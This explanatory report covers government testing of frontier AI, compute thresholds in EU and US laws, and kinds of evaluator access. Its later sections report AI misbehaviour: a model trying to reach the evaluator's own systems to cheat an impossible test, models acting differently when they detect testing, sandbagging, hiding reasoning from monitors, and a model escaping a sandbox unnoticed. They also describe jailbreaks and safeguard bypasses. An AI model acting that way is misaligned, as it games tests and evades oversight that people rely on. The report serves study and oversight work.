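# Government access to frontier AI models, compute monitoring and duties on developers

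## What governments know about frontier AI, and what they do not

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A general-purpose model can write software, explain a contract, discuss chemistry or operate a computer, whereas most earlier AI systems did a single job. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and governments learn about them mainly from what those companies publish or agree to show. Since 2023, several governments have tried to find out more for themselves by testing the models and gathering information about the computing power behind them. They have also placed legal duties on developers, meaning the companies that train models rather than those that build products on them.

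### How a developer makes a frontier model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the making of a general-purpose model as a series of stages, which overlap in practice. In the first stage, developers collect text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of what could do harm. Outsiders mostly do not know what data a developer used, because companies say little about it. Companies have some good reasons for this, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping the model secure, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted work without a licence. Outsiders' lack of information matters for safety because the data shape what the model can do. For example, researchers have shown that filtering can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, so a tester who knows what the developer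 filtered out has a better idea of where to look.

The main training run comes next. The developer feeds the data through a neural network, a very large mesh of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. These strengths are the model's weights, and anyone who holds them can run and alter the model. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). This stage leaves the largest physical trace, because the chips are made and sold, the data centre needs a power supply, and a supplier bills any developer that rents chips. An outsider cannot tell from this trace what the chips are computing or how capable the resulting model is.

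Developers then refine the raw model in a stage called post-training. They train it on chosen examples, reward good answers, and test it between rounds until it meets their specification. During this stage, the developer learns most of what can be learned about the model's dangers: which harmful requests it answered, which fixes failed, and how it scored on internal evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold). Outsiders see some of this later if the company publishes it.

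Bengio and colleagues report that improvements come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. The big training run, which is the visible part of the process, is therefore a poorer guide to capability than it used to be. Not counting the original training, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 to fine-tune one of its models on the worked reasoning of another, an expense too small to appear in any record of chip sales.

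Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any release. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public. Outsiders who test the best public model therefore cannot tell how much more capable the internal systems are. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted weak controls on internal deployment among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety.

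A developer can release a model by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting customers send queries. Outsiders can then test the model's behaviour but cannot look inside it or switch off its safeguards. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can examine the model without permission, but nobody can take it back. In both cases the developer keeps learning from feedback and usage data after release and keeps updating the system, so a test result may be out of date within months.

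An outsider could hardly repeat the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest runs will pass $1 billion by 2027.

Developers do not fully understand their own models either. They often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output, and some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Governments also hold knowledge that companies lack. When Britain set up its testing body, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security, because these require very sensitive information. A company can ask its model how to make a nerve agent, but it may not have the classified knowledge to judge how much the answer would help someone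 who meant to do it.

### Three measures and what each can find out

Evaluator access is what a developer lets an outside tester use, from ordinary queries to the model's internals and company records. Testers use it to find out what a particular model can do. It works only for models the government already knows about.

In compute monitoring, a government collects information on AI chips, data centres, cloud customers or training runs to establish who could be building a frontier model. This relies on the physical trace described above. If training takes tens of thousands of chips, a list of who has that many chips is also a list of who could be training. The list becomes less complete to the extent that developers can get the same capability from less hardware, or from computation after training.

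A duty on the developer specifies what the company must do or disclose. The company may have to report serious incidents to an authority or publish a safety framework, which states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Much of this began as voluntary practice. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of the practice into law.

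Suppose a company no ministry has heard of rents 50,000 chips and trains a powerful model on them. Government evaluators cannot test the model because they do not know it exists. A rule requiring cloud providers to report large customers would alert the government to the company, but would not reveal what the model can do. A legal duty to notify the authorities would also apply to the company, but officials with no other source of information could not tell if the company ignored it.

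People often confuse these measures with stronger ones, such as licensing. A licence is government permission that a developer must obtain before it trains or releases a model, and a government can test models for years without requiring one. The clearest example is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), as the order is titled, instructs agencies to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", those that pass a classified threshold of cyber capability. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order specifies that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

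One critic disputes this in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, calling the scheme effectively a licensing requirement because no developer acting in its own interest would stay out. The argument has some merit. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the federal government is an important customer for many of the companies concerned. But even if developers feel pressure to take the test, the order gives officials no means of forbidding a release if they dislike what they find in those 30 days.

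Monitoring chips is different from restricting their sale. Export controls forbid sellers to supply certain buyers and are meant to keep capability away from a rival. Compute monitoring records who owns the chips, where they are, or who rents time on them, without blocking sales. It can cover a government's own companies and those of its allies.

### Two testing institutes and one regulator

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models and researches their risks. It is not a regulator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said at the outset that the institute would not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to a parliamentary answer by the minister for AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026). Cavanaugh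 and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that this work depends on the companies' goodwill, because AISI has no legal power to make them share a model. They report that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Britain regained access after 17 days. The effect of a mere request gives some support to the critic's view of what "voluntary" means in Washington.

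British ministers have so far had to rely on persuasion. In October 2026 Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a clause the government proposed that month would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems.

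The American counterpart has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department, which renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It is now called CAISSI, and its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It can also assess models with public weights, as it did with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISSI has no legal power over developers, and the director of the National Security Agency, not CAISSI, decides which models count as covered frontier models under the executive order. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated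 Press report, put CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

The European AI Office is the only one of the three bodies with legal powers. It belongs to the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, and supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models through the office since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Access to a model can include its source code, according to the legal text on the Commission's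 page *Article 92*. Developers do not need the office's permission to release a model.

A government can have legal powers but too few staff to use them. The EU's AI Office employs more than 125 people (European Commission, *European AI Office*), but much of their work is promoting the use of AI. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. An analysis by the group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

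### Why act, and why hold back

The general case for government action is that developers judge their own products while much of the risk falls on other people. Outsiders cannot check a company's internal tests, and a company that delays a release to test for longer may lose customers to a less careful rival. The victims of a fraud or cyberattack that a model made easier had no say in that decision. By contrast, ABC News notes that a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds the commercial argument that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, and says trust has suffered since AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems in 2026.

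One general argument for restraint is that the tests are immature. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models tuned to sound warm made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors, including unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Models can also perform worse in tests than they do elsewhere. A law that relies on such measurements may entrench the wrong ones. Another concern is delay. Fenwick observes that the 30-day window comes before release to trusted partners, so the delay to the open market can be longer. Countries also compete, and a government that slows its own developers has no assurance that others will do the same. The White House credits American leadership in AI partly to its refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation".

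These objections are stronger against some measures than others. Weak tests are a serious problem for licensing, because the test result decides whether a model can be released. They are a weaker argument against access, since evaluators can hardly improve their tests without seeing the models. Competition between countries is a reason to avoid delaying releases, but reporting a training run or an incident need not delay them. The objection to reporting is therefore about paperwork and protecting trade secrets.

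## Which models and developers the rules cover

Legislators and officials have used four methods to decide which models and developers their rules cover. The first is to cover every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The second is to cover companies above a certain size, usually measured by revenue. The third is to cover models that score above a certain level on capability tests, and the fourth is to let an official designate models case by case. Most current rules combine at least two of these methods.

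### The lines in current laws and bills

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). This puts it in the class of models with systemic risk, which carries the heaviest duties. The developer can try to persuade the European Commission that its model does not belong in that class. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users.

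California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to and intends to use that much compute. A "large frontier developer", which has more duties, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. A large company therefore cannot avoid the extra duties by putting its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the revenue threshold was originally $100 million, and the bill's backers raised it to address opponents' concerns.

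New York now uses the same figures, but the earlier bill text from the New York State Senate covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It defined a "large developer" as a company that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the 2026 amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. A company that trains enormous models before it has much revenue therefore no longer counts as "large". The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does a law with the same two thresholds that Illinois adopted in July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026)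 describes the three state laws as, in effect, a national framework.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps the 10^26 threshold and divides developers above it into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months. One sponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, argued in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that tying coverage to AI investment spares start-ups from red tape. However, a company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier, so a laboratory that had spent $12 billion on AI and earned $40 million would stay in the lowest one.

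South Korea's AI Basic Act also uses 10^26, but only as one of three conditions. Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, explains that the model must also be state of the art and have the potential for widespread, significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. When the Act took effect in January 2026, the government believed no existing model qualified, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*.

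Executive Order 14409 determines which models it covers by a classified cyber threshold, not by the computing power used to train them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, applies the threshold. President Biden's 2023 order, by contrast, applied to models trained with a very large amount of computing power, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

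| Rule | Compute line | Other tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Developer can contest; Commission can designate models below the line | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for "large" developers | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Same as California | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Same as California | From 1 January 2027 |
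| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology and potential for wide impact, both required | In force |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | More than 10^26 | Large: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Introduced July 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | None | Classified cyber benchmark, with determination by the NSA director | Voluntary scheme |

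### Calculating a model's training compute

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Running the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, so the formula uses only the parameters that are active for a given token.

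Take a model with 500 billion active parameters (5 × 10^11) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10^13):

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

A training run of 6 × 10^25 operations is six times the EU threshold and 40 percent below California's. When the run ended, the EU would presume that the model posed systemic risk, and the developer would have duties there but none under California's SB 53. California also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the model would become a frontier model there if these used another 4 × 10^25 operations. That is quite possible, because much of the recent improvement in models has come from post-training.

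Now suppose the developer uses this model's outputs to help train a much smaller one, a technique called distillation. The small model has 30 billion parameters (3 × 10^10) and trains on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13):

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The result is about a quarter of the EU threshold and less than 3 percent of California's, although the small model may have acquired much of the large model's ability.

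The EU total depends on how much of the text the large model wrote. A recital of the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If the large model wrote a tenth of the 15 trillion tokens, this adds 1.5 × 10^24 operations, and the small model is still well below the threshold. If it wrote all of them, the total rises to about 1.8 × 10^25, above the threshold. California's definition does not mention synthetic data.

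An inspector can also estimate the size of a training run from the hardware. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days and cost roughly $140 million. A company could hardly carry out a run that large by accident or without its finance staff knowing.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

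*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the case for using compute. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, can calculate the amount with little effort, and cannot easily reduce it without getting a weaker model. Heim and Koessler proposed the threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They did not claim that compute measures danger, and thought the precautions for each model should be chosen using other evidence.

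A compute threshold can be applied earlier than one based on capability or revenue. Nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet, and a company's revenue may not pass $500 million until long after its model is in use. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to advise every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, on whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the determination is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. Compute makes an early and simple determination possible, but verification is harder than supporters of compute thresholds sometimes suggest. Companies seldom publish parameter and token counts, so an outsider needs either the company's records or good information about its chips.

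Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models now outperform much larger predecessors because developers keep improving training methods and data. If such progress halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a dangerous capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, far below the threshold in every American law. Chips also become cheaper over the same period, so a fixed threshold starts to cover models that nobody would call frontier.

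Distillation makes the problem worse. DeepSeek's reported $10,000 fine-tuning run was too small to reach any threshold. The first version of New York's Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, as JD Supra describes, but the amended Act has no such clause. Even the first version might have missed the small model in the example above. On the same assumptions about chips, its training would cost a little under $4 million, though at $3 an hour it would cost between $5 million and $6 million, which is above the threshold.

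The American definitions count the compute used to train and modify a model, but not the compute it uses while answering. A developer that gets better results from the same weights by letting the model work for longer therefore comes no closer to the threshold.

Supporters of thresholds point out that governments can update the number, but the laws differ in who may do so and in which direction. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new Act. In California, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a new state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. It also had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a model already covered. SB 53 has neither feature. Its drafters also removed a power for the Attorney General to adjust which developers the law covers and substituted the yearly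 advice, so any change now needs a vote of the legislature. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still treats which companies to cover as one of the main choices in carrying out the law.

Under the FRONTIER Act bill, a Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, but could only raise them. Raising them would exempt ordinary models as hardware improves. More efficient algorithms, however, are a reason to lower the thresholds, which would require Congress to act.

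The other reply is to combine tests, and the effect depends on how the rule joins them. South Korea requires a model to meet all three of its conditions, and California counts a developer as "large" only if it meets both a compute test and a revenue test. Each condition added this way narrows coverage, which protects small companies but does nothing about small models with dangerous abilities. California's legislators acknowledged this gap in the Act itself, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. The EU makes its second test an alternative to the first, so the Commission can reach a distilled model below 10^25 if it finds out about the model.

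Compute is a reasonable way to choose which developers must come forward, provided that officials can add the models it misses. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called South Korea's compute threshold "blunt" in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) and asked for oversight based on performance instead. This is a good objection to using compute as the final judgement on a model. It is less persuasive against using compute as a filter, since someone must still decide which of the many thousands of models are worth the expense of a performance test.

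### The classified threshold in the United States

Executive Order 14409 is the main attempt to define covered models by performance. It instructs the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified benchmarking process and determine the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had 60 days, until 1 August 2026. The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, after consultation with other officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold, deciding whether each model meets it, or both.

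Such a test can catch distilled models that compute thresholds miss, because a small model that is good at breaking into computers should score well however little compute was used to train it. But the order's benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that gave excellent help with a biological weapon and was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns of gaps if the criteria are narrow or major developers decline to take part. Breaking Defense (2026) contends that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. Both can be right, because the agency can test any model that it can buy access to or download, but the order gives it no power to demand one before release.

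Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, grants that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Secrecy also makes the test harder to game. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, or stop just short of the passing score, as a company can plan a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay under California's compute threshold. The protection is incomplete because the order lets agencies share assessments with developers. A company that submitted several models and learned the result for each could begin to guess the passing score.

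Hickok complains that people outside the process cannot learn what the threshold is, how the government chose it, or whether officials apply it consistently. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress. A company that suspected the NSA of treating a rival more leniently would have little evidence to check. For drug approvals and environmental permits, by comparison, the government publishes at least some of its criteria or keeps records that courts and independent experts can eventually review.

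The threshold also makes planning difficult for developers, because they can't calculate a score on a test they haven't seen the way they can calculate compute before buying chips. The order helps somewhat by letting a developer ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies, but by then the company may have paid for most of the training. This uncertainty is probably tolerable in a voluntary scheme where the consequence is a request for up to 30 days' early access. It would be much harder to justify if Congress attached fines or a power to block release to the same threshold.

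Others object to the choice of agency. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes the final determination, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises having the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Without outside validation, nobody else with the right expertise can catch a mistake. Formally, the Treasury and CISA help build the benchmark, and the director must consult before deciding, but all of these bodies are part of the government.

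The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres have secure facilities and experienced staff, and do not depend on AI companies for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement would probably catch technical errors but add some delay. It would do less to reassure someone who distrusts the government's motives, because the centres already work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

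## Kinds of access and what each lets an evaluator find out

Suppose an evaluator at a government institute wants to know whether a new model gives real help with a serious cyberattack. The developer might offer only a customer account, or it might let the evaluator examine the model's internals and the developer's own test records. The kind of access can change whether the evaluator finds the model harmless or dangerous.

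Evaluators usually describe access by how much of the model they can see. With black-box access, they send queries and examine the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals or the ability to train the model further, and white-box access gives full access to the internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses this scale to sort what companies have given outside testers so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to things such as source code, training data and internal test results. It finds that access deeper than queries is rare and that developers decide who gets it.

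Stephen Casper and others made the best-known case against relying on queries alone in 2024. As Charnock and colleagues relay it, an evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on the prompting techniques used. Queries are also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. The 2026 paper, which Casper also co-wrote, recommends deeper access for models that pose greater risks, but it doesn't conclude that every model needs white-box testing.

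### Queries with and without safeguards

If an evaluator uses a customer account to ask for help breaking into a company's network, the model will probably refuse. OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model past its safeguards. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers higher risk, and an evaluator who keeps asking about break-ins may well end up with one. The evaluator learns how the model responds to a suspicious customer, but little about what it can do. The developer reveals no trade secrets by giving this kind of access, since any customer has it.

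Refusals are still worth testing, because most attackers are also outsiders to the company. AISI tests them by acting as an attacker. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of tests, found "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, for every system tested. For two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of one and more than seven hours for the other. Those attacks concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects, and jailbreaks for other subjects were often much easier to find. A jailbreak shows that the model will answer, but not whether the answer would help an attacker.

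To find out what a model can do, an evaluator needs a version without refusals or filters. AISI used such versions for its hardest cyber test to date, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials, and had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

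The evaluator can now conclude that the model can break into a small, well-secured network by itself once the safeguards are off. This is much more worrying than a refusal, but it doesn't show that the model could break into a real company's network. Zorz notes that the test network had automated protection but nobody responding to the attack, and that AISI had to turn off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

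AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. That takes a different experiment, in which one group works with the model and another works without it, as AISI has done in biology. Non-experts who used frontier models to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions compared with a group that had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the benefit was clear but its size was uncertain. A similar trial with hacking tasks would come closest to answering the evaluator's question.

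How much a model helps attackers depends on what they can already get elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts sceptics' argument about Claude Mythos Preview, which its developer, Anthropic, considered unusually dangerous. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If a comparable model is already on sale, an evaluator can learn little from a high score about how much the new one adds.

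Lending out a version without safeguards is also dangerous. A dishonest evaluator could use it in a real attack, and leaked notes from the evaluator would give others working methods for getting past the public version's safeguards.

### How much a failed test proves

A successful break-in shows that the model can do it under the test's conditions. A failure shows much less, as AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 illustrates. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises and completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The model failed another simulation, "Cooling Tower", which was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. AISI warned against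 concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the part of the simulation with ordinary IT systems.

The warning was justified. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. With so few runs, chance could explain the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones. But it would have been wrong to conclude from the first Cooling Tower result that this model family could not complete the simulation.

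A short calculation shows how weak the evidence from a few failures is. If a model succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is

(1 − p)^10

A model that succeeds on 26 percent of attempts has about a 5 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. Ten straight failures therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a success rate of about a quarter. A hundred straight failures lower the upper limit on the success rate to about 3 percent, but an attacker who could try 100 times at that rate would still have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 100 runs come to about $17,000, which a criminal group could afford as well as a government.

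The calculation also assumes that the evaluator uses the model as skilfully as an attacker would. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best setup matched the performance of an ordinary one with only about 13 percent as many tokens. The token budget matters too, since Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens in the April simulations.

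Tests can also exaggerate danger. The security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could find a flaw in a common browser and write code to exploit it. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains that the test was run with the browser's sandbox disabled. The sandbox is the barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer, and an attacker would have to get through it as well.

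### Visible reasoning and activity logs

When a model fails a task, the evaluator needs to know whether it lacked the skill, declined to try or ran into a fault in the test. The evaluator can look for the cause in the activity log, which lists the commands the model ran and their results, and in the chain of thought, which is the text many models write as they work through a problem.

AISI discovered the value of these records when it accidentally set up a cyber test that was impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by writing and running code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. A score sheet would have recorded only a failure. AISI found other cases by searching its transcripts with an automated monitor, but it treats its counts as lower limits because the monitor misses some.

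Transcripts can also contain signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Models can sandbag when researchers tell them to. In 2025, AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts and found no model reasoning about sandbagging of its own accord, although a few models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. Recognising the test weakens reassuring results in particular, because the evaluator can't tell whether a model that behaved well would do the same with a real target.

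*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended reading models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but warned that the opportunity might not last. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how models might become harder to audit and monitor. AISI then tracked the problem in its tests of unreleased models. Its December 2026 publication, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that several properties monitoring depends on are weakening. According to the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

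A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes tests in which AISI asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest problems earlier models solved would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

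In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it didn't refuse, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The result therefore shows a risk in relying on weak sandboxes and monitors that see only actions, rather than a general failure of monitoring.

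OpenAI also expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they improve. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better after the main training run are also better at reasoning without writing out the steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect proxies.

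A transcript with no sign of an attack plan is weaker evidence than it was a year or two ago, though one that contains a plan is still as useful. Developers have commercial reasons to guard transcripts, since a rival could use them for distillation. Logs of a successful cyber test may also contain a working attack.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning access lets an evaluator train the model further on chosen examples. This can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses and gives a better estimate of the most the model could do. AISI acknowledges that it often lacks this access and may therefore underestimate what models can do, especially in the hands of an attacker.

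A model might solve 2 of 20 hacking tasks at first, then 12 of 20 after an evaluator trains it for a week on similar exercises. The training may have taught the model new skills or drawn out ones it already had. The difference hardly matters if the developer plans to publish the weights, because attackers can do the same training. But if customers can only send queries, the second score overstates what they could get from the model.

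Charnock and colleagues also put log-probabilities at this level of access. These show how likely the model is to produce a given piece of text. Suppose the model would write the first step of a working attack once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator limited to queries would need about 10,000 attempts to expect to see it once, but one with log-probabilities can calculate the chance almost immediately if they already know which text to look for. The drawback for the developer is that a skilled outsider can use the same numbers to work out details of the model's size and design.

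### Activations and weights

White-box access lets an evaluator examine a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a request. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise activation patterns that tend to accompany deception. If the model fails a hacking task and the probe detects such a pattern, the evaluator has reason to suspect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and test again. If the probe detects nothing, the failure is slightly stronger evidence that the model lacks the skill, but not proof.

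The evidence for probes is mixed. AISI found that probes detected sandbagging well in small models on both easy and hard tasks, whereas monitors that read only the outputs and reasoning got worse as the tasks became harder. Both methods were less accurate with a larger model on a longer task that involved outside tools. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model as of January 2026. Most of the evidence for the benefits of such testing therefore comes from models with public weights.

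Access to activations and training signals carries the greatest commercial risk, because an evaluator may be able to use them to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even the weights. The developer can reduce this risk by letting the evaluator run approved analyses on the developer's servers, so that the weights never leave them.

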